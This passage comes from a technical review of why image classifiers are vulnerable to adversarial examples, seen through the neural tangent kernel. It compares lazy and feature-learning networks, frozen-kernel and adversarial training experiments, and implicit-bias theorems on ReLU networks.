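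Weak gradients could also explain why attacks from centred models transfer poorly, since an attack that follows the wrong direction will be ineffective on any model. They could also explain why the linearized version loses its apparent robustness, because PGD can follow the correct gradient of the network's earlier output. The main evidence against this explanation is that the initial kernel also gives a discontinuous model, yet PGD reduced its accuracy from 34.1% to zero. PGD can therefore succeed on at least some centred models, although that one was probably easy to fool because it had learned so little.

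The 76.1% result needs the most caution. Loo and colleagues obtained it by adversarial training on the frozen kernel from ordinary training, and it is almost 19 points higher than the result for the adversarial kernel. They have no clear explanation, but speculate that a model may benefit from learning the global structure of the data before fitting its local structure, or that adversarial training is more stable when only linear weights change. However, if PGD misses the jumps, adversarial training could also teach the model to resist PGD without making it robust to other attacks. Attacks that need no gradients or are transferred from ordinary networks would be a better test.

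*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) used the NTK to design training images that would make a network robust without adversarial training. It also revisited Ilyas and colleagues' work with altered training data and concluded that this kind of robustness is harder to obtain than earlier results had suggested.

### Visible features in the learned kernel

The eigenvectors of the learned kernels provide evidence that does not depend on the strength of an attack. An eigenvector $u_i$ of the kernel matrix is a list of 500 numbers, one per image, so it cannot be displayed directly. Loo and colleagues converted it into a direction in the space of weights,

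$$v_i \propto \nabla_\theta\big(u_i^\top f(X;\theta)\big),$$

and then searched for images whose gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ aligned as closely as possible with $v_i$ or with its opposite. They did this for the output for the class "dog", and found that other outputs gave similar images.

The images for the initial kernel's top four eigenvectors looked like noise. After ordinary training, they contained some edges that resembled CIFAR-10 objects but were mostly uninterpretable. After adversarial training, they clearly showed objects from different classes. Loo and colleagues think this supports the idea in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training cleans up features that ordinary training has already partly learned. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) found, without using kernels, that ordinary training on three image datasets learned mainly non-robust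 features, while adversarial training strengthened the robust ones.

The noise from the initial kernel does not necessarily contradict Tsilivis and Kempe's pictures, in which top features of a fixed kernel represented colour and horizontal edges. Those pictures show how a feature responds to small changes in an existing photograph, and they come from the kernels of much simpler networks.

### What happens later in training

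In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a common adversarial training schedule, which divides the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, stayed almost still until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and then changed again until the end of training. The consensus that Cagnetta and colleagues had described by 2023, that the kernel evolves rapidly at first and then changes only in scale, omits this later phase. Tsilivis and Kempe could not have observed it because they kept the learning rate constant.

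The later phase also shows that effective rank is not a reliable sign of robustness. Up to epoch 100, adversarially trained networks had a higher effective rank than normally trained ones, as Loo and colleagues had reported. But after the drop, networks trained normally, with FGSM and with PGD had similar effective ranks, even though their robustness differed greatly. A fourth network, trained with a variant called TE that avoids robust overfitting, had a lower effective rank.

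Class specialization was more informative. When Li and colleagues computed the kernel on attacked images, networks with class specialization near 1 were more robust, but they found no such pattern on clean images.

Li and colleagues also report that different training methods produce the same kernel in the early phase, and that the kernels diverge only after the learning rate drops. But Loo and colleagues describe the adversarial kernel as distinct from the ordinary one within the first few epochs. The disagreement may partly be a matter of degree, since Loo and colleagues also found the two kernels relatively close.

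Random initialization complicates such comparisons. When Li and colleagues drew the starting weights from different distributions, the networks reached similar accuracy and their kernels changed in similar ways, but the final kernels differed. A large kernel distance between two networks does not necessarily mean that one is more robust.

The learning rate affects the kernel in ordinary training too. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found that larger learning rates make the kernel align more closely with the labels, and that most of this alignment happens while the sharpness of the loss (its greatest curvature) is falling. A fair comparison of kernels from ordinary and adversarial training therefore needs the same learning-rate schedule in both.

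### Changes to training

If the early kernel is much the same under either method, there is little reason to spend compute on attacks early in training. Li and colleagues tried training on only clean images at first, then switching to attacked ones. On their hardware, an epoch took 25 seconds with clean images and 90 seconds with attacked images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for TE at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

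| Start of adversarial training | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | 18,000 s | 81.9% | 55.2% | 50.5% |
| Epoch 100 | 11,500 s | 81.2% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| Epoch 140 | 8,900 s | 81.4% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Epoch 160 | 7,600 s | 78.3% | 49.6% | 43.2% |

Li and colleagues say that the method does not sacrifice robustness, but starting at epoch 100 lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 points, and starting at epoch 140 lowers it by 3.3. Still, the network can acquire most of its robustness in the last 60 epochs, which cuts training time by about half. These results are more trustworthy than those for frozen kernels because they concern ordinary networks and include stronger attacks than PGD.

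Li and colleagues also examined batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images, and the network keeps running averages to use at test time. When they removed the running averages and used the current batch's statistics throughout, clean accuracy hardly changed but robust test accuracy fell. They attribute this to attacked images having different statistics, which vary from batch to batch.

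Batch normalization also strongly affected Loo and colleagues' frozen-kernel experiment. They fixed the running averages in most runs because changing them changes the kernel. When they let the averages change, the centred model's clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 30.8%, although the measured kernel distance was only 0.0012. Kernel distance can therefore be small even when a change greatly affects a model's predictions.

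Li and colleagues studied catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against one-step FGSM suddenly loses its robustness on test images. They suspected that FGSM adds a pattern to the training images that the network can use as a shortcut. To imitate this, they trained a network with TE but applied the same random crop or flip to every image in a batch. This network also lost its robustness, and its kernel came to resemble that of the FGSM-trained network. Adding separate noise to each image prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, the similar kernels are only indirect evidence that FGSM creates the suspected shortcut.

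### Newer architectures

Nearly all of these measurements come from ResNet-18 or smaller convolutional networks, and no one appears to have repeated the frozen-kernel experiments on transformers. In the closest recent work, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image-classification transformers on corrupted images but did not measure the NTK. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the corruptions used in training but not on others, and it did not fundamentally change the models' sparse features. Blurring and similar corruptions are much weaker than worst-case attacks, and fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned its features. The result therefore does not establish whether adversarial training from scratch would give a transformer a different kernel, as it does for a ResNet.

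## Are networks that learn features vulnerable for the same reasons?

Networks that learn features are vulnerable for partly the same reasons. Theorists have proved that two-layer ReLU networks can learn features and still be easy to fool, and a fixed ReLU kernel has much the same weakness on the simple datasets in those proofs. But feature learning can also make a network robust where its fixed kernel remains fragile. On real images, attacks computed from the initial kernel fail against networks that have learned features.

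### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

A network can be infinitely wide and still learn features, depending on how its output and learning rate scale with the width $m$. The lazy two-layer network has a factor of $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum. If the factor is $1/m$ instead and the learning rate grows in proportion to $m$, each neuron moves by an amount of order 1 at any width, so the kernel changes during training. The output also changes by order 1, which keeps training stable.

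*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) analyzes fully connected networks trained for a fixed number of steps. It proves that if the outputs neither blow up nor stay still as the width grows, the infinite-width limit either learns features in its last hidden layer or follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The NTK scaling gives a kernel limit, and so does the default scaling in common software when the learning rate is small enough for stability. The paper proposes the maximal update parametrization as an alternative, which lets every layer change as much as possible without blowing up. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the analysis to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, under which the neural tangent limit still learns no features.

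Yang and Hu also showed that in every feature-learning limit, the network's function at initialization is zero. This removes the random gradient behind Wang and colleagues' theorem about lazy networks. For 784-pixel inputs and $m = 10{,}000$ neurons, replacing the factor $1/\sqrt m$ with $1/m$ reduces the length of that gradient from about 20 to 0.2. If a very wide network with the factor $1/m$ is vulnerable to adversarial examples, the vulnerability must therefore come from something it learned.

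### A bias towards fragile networks

Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and the training method determines which one a network reaches. Researchers call this effect the implicit bias of training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that this bias can lead to fragile networks even when robust ones exist.

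They study two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained by gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Roughly, training favours small weights that still give every training point an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. This holds for any finite width and any starting weights, so even a network that begins in the kernel regime ends up with such weights if it fits the data and trains for long enough.

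The theorem assumes $n$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles, with a fixed share of the points in each class. It also requires $n \le (d+1)/(3(q+1))$, where $q$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. Under these conditions, a single vector proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, with a length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, flips the network's answer at every training point when it is subtracted from positive points and added to negative ones. Another network fits the same data and resists changes of order $\sqrt d$.

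The condition on $n$ is strict. For inputs of MNIST's size, it allows 261 points if they are exactly orthogonal, but only about five if they are random.

An example from the paper shows why small weights can be fragile. It has $d$ points at right angles to each other, half in each class, and one neuron for each point. With weights $2x_i/d$ and bias −1, each neuron responds only to its own point, and an attacker must move an input by $\sqrt d/2$ to reach the decision boundary. Halving the weights and setting the biases to zero leaves every training output unchanged. But each point now lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons, so one small change can switch on every neuron of the opposite class. For $d = 784$, where inputs have length 28, the distance to the boundary falls from 14 to about 1.4.

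Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, far more than the theorem allows. The same kind of perturbation still worked on at least 92% of the training points, and the size of the perturbation hardly changed as the width went from 100 to 8,000 neurons. However, they trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, much longer than usual, and tested the perturbation only on training points.

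A fixed kernel has the same weakness. If the training points are at right angles and scaled to length 1, the kernel matrix of the infinitely wide ReLU network with trained hidden weights is half the identity. Moving a positive training point a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $-\sum_i y_i x_i$ lowers its output from 1 to about $1 - \varepsilon\sqrt n/2$. The output therefore changes sign at $\varepsilon \approx 2/\sqrt n$, or $2\sqrt{d/n}$ in the original units. The direction and rate match the theorem, so feature learning is not necessary for this vulnerability.

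### Neurons that average clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. Their data consist of $k$ clusters whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. Each cluster has one label, and each class contains a fixed share of the clusters. Gradient flow produces a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but a single perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips almost all of its answers. A robust network for the same data needs only one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps it inactive on inputs from other clusters.

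The assumptions are still demanding. With exactly perpendicular cluster centres and inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, the data condition allows nine clusters if each centre is 55 from zero and each input is only about 1 from its centre. If inputs are about as far from their centre as the centre is from zero, even two clusters require about 1.4 million dimensions.

Frei and colleagues stress that their result lies outside the kernel regime. Yet they explain it by comparison with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier is accurate, but it responds to changes along every cluster centre at once, whichever cluster the input belongs to. A linear classifier is a fixed-kernel model, so the explanation is not specific to feature learning.

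Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a more specific account of what the neurons learn, and a remedy. When the initial weights are tiny, each neuron first turns towards a weighted sum of the inputs that activate it. ReLU weights these inputs equally, so the neuron turns towards the average of all the clusters in its class. Min and Vidal replace ReLU with

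$$\frac{\sigma(a^\top x)^p}{\|a\|^{p-1}},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's weight vector and σ is ReLU. For $p \ge 3$, inputs closer in angle to $a$ count for more, and the neuron tends to turn towards a single cluster.

Min and Vidal proved that, with centres of length 1, a classifier built from class averages fails under a change of about $1/\sqrt k$, while one built from individual centres withstands changes of up to about 0.71, the best possible. Their claim that training reaches these classifiers was partly a conjecture, because their proof covers only early training on data placed exactly at the centres.

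*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the ReLU part of the conjecture for networks with fixed output weights and small initial hidden weights. After a finite training time, every neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres. For $k$ clusters, the proof needs an input dimension of order $k^{10}$, which is 10 billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1. In simulations with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions were enough to produce the averaging.

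To see what feature learning adds, suppose the training set consists of the $k$ centres, half in each class, and only the hidden weights train. For a fixed kernel, let $s$ be its slope for inputs at right angles divided by its value for identical inputs. This ratio is 1/2 for ReLU, 1/6 for Min and Vidal's activation with $p=3$ in high dimensions, and 0 for $u^2$. When $k$ is large, an attacker can reach the decision boundary by moving an input a distance of about $1/(s\sqrt k)$.

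| Activation | Hidden neurons | Change needed | With 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Fixed kernel | $2/\sqrt k$ | 0.06 |
| ReLU | Aligned with class averages | $1/\sqrt k$ | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, $p=3$ | Fixed kernel | $6/\sqrt k$ | 0.19 |
| Polynomial, $p=3$ | Aligned with single centres | $\sqrt2/2$ | 0.71 |
| $u^2$ | Fixed kernel | $\sqrt2/2$ | 0.71 |

With ReLU, both models are fragile because their outputs respond to every cluster. Feature averaging only halves the distance. With the polynomial activation, feature learning removes the dependence on the number of clusters, which the fixed kernel of the same network cannot do. The $u^2$ kernel is equally robust without learning features because it has no linear term, but it cannot distinguish $x$ from $-x$.

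Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Larger values of $p$ gave higher robust accuracy under a strong variant of PGD. But the networks started from ordinary initial weights, and their neurons did not learn individual digits, so the result is not good evidence that Min and Vidal's explanation holds on real images. They suspect the networks with larger $p$ were more robust because their hidden features collapsed less onto a few directions.

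### More detailed labels

Li and colleagues found another remedy by training the network to identify the cluster instead of only the class. They proved that each neuron then aligns with a single centre and that the resulting two-class classifier is robust to perturbations up to order $\sqrt d$. Detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness, because a fragile network can also fit them, so training has to favour the robust solution.

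They tested the idea by training ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the ten classes divided into two groups. Some networks learned the ten original labels and others only the two groups. To get a two-class prediction from a ten-class network, they added the outputs for one group and subtracted those for the other. The networks trained on ten labels were more robust to PGD on both datasets.

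A fixed kernel trained with squared loss could not produce this difference. Its predictions are linear in the labels, so adding and subtracting the ten outputs gives the same function as two-class training. The improvement must therefore come from feature learning or a different loss.

The theorem's two-class classifier combines probabilities rather than raw outputs, which affects its robustness. A fixed ReLU kernel trained on the exact cluster centres also withstands changes of up to 0.71 if the classifier picks the cluster with the largest output. Detailed labels can therefore help even without feature learning, if the classifier uses them nonlinearly.

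### How adversarial training changes learned features

*Feature Purification* gives a different reason for fragility. In its theory, each neuron learns a useful feature together with a small amount of many others, and adversarial training removes this mixture. Suppose the features are all at right angles to one another, and a neuron has weight 1 on its own feature and ±0.05 on each of 10,000 others. An ordinary input that contains ten of the other features, each with strength 1, typically shifts the neuron by only 0.16. But an attack of length 0.2 spread over all 10,000 can shift it by 1, enough to cancel its own feature. A fixed kernel can also contain such mixtures, but training cannot remove them.

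The paper also tested individual layers of a convolutional network. It froze the early layers at weights from adversarial training and trained the later layers on clean images. Robust accuracy was still 0%, so robust early features were not enough to make the network robust. Loo and colleagues' frozen-kernel experiment seems to suggest the opposite, but that experiment froze the tangent features of the whole network, and PGD may have overestimated the model's robustness.

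*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* tracks how a two-layer convolutional network, with an activation that is cubic near zero, learns from artificial images made of patches. Each class has a strong robust feature that appears in few patches and a weak non-robust feature that appears in many. In the paper's simulation, one patch contains the robust feature at strength 2 and 15 patches contain the non-robust feature at strength 1.

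Let $A$ and $B$ be a neuron's weights on the robust and non-robust features. Early in ordinary training, they grow at rates proportional to

$$2^3A^2 = 8A^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 15\cdot 1^3B^2 = 15B^2.$$

Since each weight speeds up its own growth, a small advantage becomes a large one. If both weights start at the same value, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes very large. The network then classifies the training images correctly, and learning almost stops. With a fixed kernel, the growth rates would stay near their initial ratio of 8 to 15, so the network would neglect the robust feature much less.

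Adversarial training begins in the same way. In the simulation, the attack budget is 1.2, so an attacker can erase the non-robust feature but can remove at most 60% of the robust one. Once $B$ is large enough for the attack to exploit, training on the attacked images stops increasing it, and $A$ catches up. The change came after about 150 of the 1,000 steps, and robust accuracy was zero until then. This fits the finding in the previous section that real networks can train on clean images first and gain most of their robustness later. The proof covers a one-step attack and a two-layer network, so it does not establish that deep networks go through the same two phases.

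### Experiments that vary feature learning

In the most direct recent comparison, Yadav and colleagues added feature learning to Gaussian and Laplacian kernels using a method called Recursive Feature Machines. The method fits a kernel model $f$, then averages its input gradients into a matrix

$$M = \frac1n\sum_i \nabla_x f(x_i)\,\nabla_x f(x_i)^\top.$$

It then replaces $K(x,x')$ with $K(\sqrt M x,\sqrt M x')$ and refits the model. This stretches the input space along the directions that most affected the previous prediction.

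Yadav and colleagues repeated this up to five times. The original kernels were often more robust than the learned ones, especially when feature learning had improved clean accuracy. The difference was clear on two datasets of handwritten characters, KMNIST and QMNIST, and small on FashionMNIST. With the Laplacian kernel, more rounds of feature learning lowered robust accuracy. This could be because stretching the important directions increases the effect of small changes along them. The exception was SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where feature learning raised the Gaussian kernel's accuracy by 20 percentage points and made it the most robust model they tested.

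These results do not show what happens when a neural network leaves the kernel regime, since neither kernel is an NTK and the method differs from gradient descent. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) varied a network's initial weights to move it between lazy training and feature learning, then tested it with random noise, not adversarial noise. The feature-learning network was more robust to noise in the space around the data, but noise along the data's surface affected both networks similarly.

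Earlier results on the effect of feature learning also conflict. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks became robust on two MNIST digits once their weights could move far enough. In Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic problem, however, the fully trained network was at least as sensitive as the lazy one because it had learned at least as much of the target. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to move one architecture gradually from the kernel regime to feature learning and compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

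### Shared causes and shared perturbations

It is well established that both lazy networks and networks that learn features can be vulnerable. The claim that they are vulnerable for the same reason is stronger, and the claim that the same perturbations fool both is a separate one. Two models can be vulnerable for the same reason but to different perturbations. For example, the random gradient in Wang and colleagues' theorem makes every lazy network fragile, but its direction depends on the starting weights. By contrast, in the patch model, replacing one class's weak features with another's fools any network that relies on them, however far its weights moved in training.

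Both stronger claims hold for ReLU networks on perpendicular points or clusters. The output responds to many points or clusters at once, and the same direction fools both the fixed kernel and the trained network. Both claims have much less support on real images, where attacks computed from the initial kernel fooled Tsilivis and Kempe's lazy networks but not Loo and colleagues' fully trained ResNet-18.
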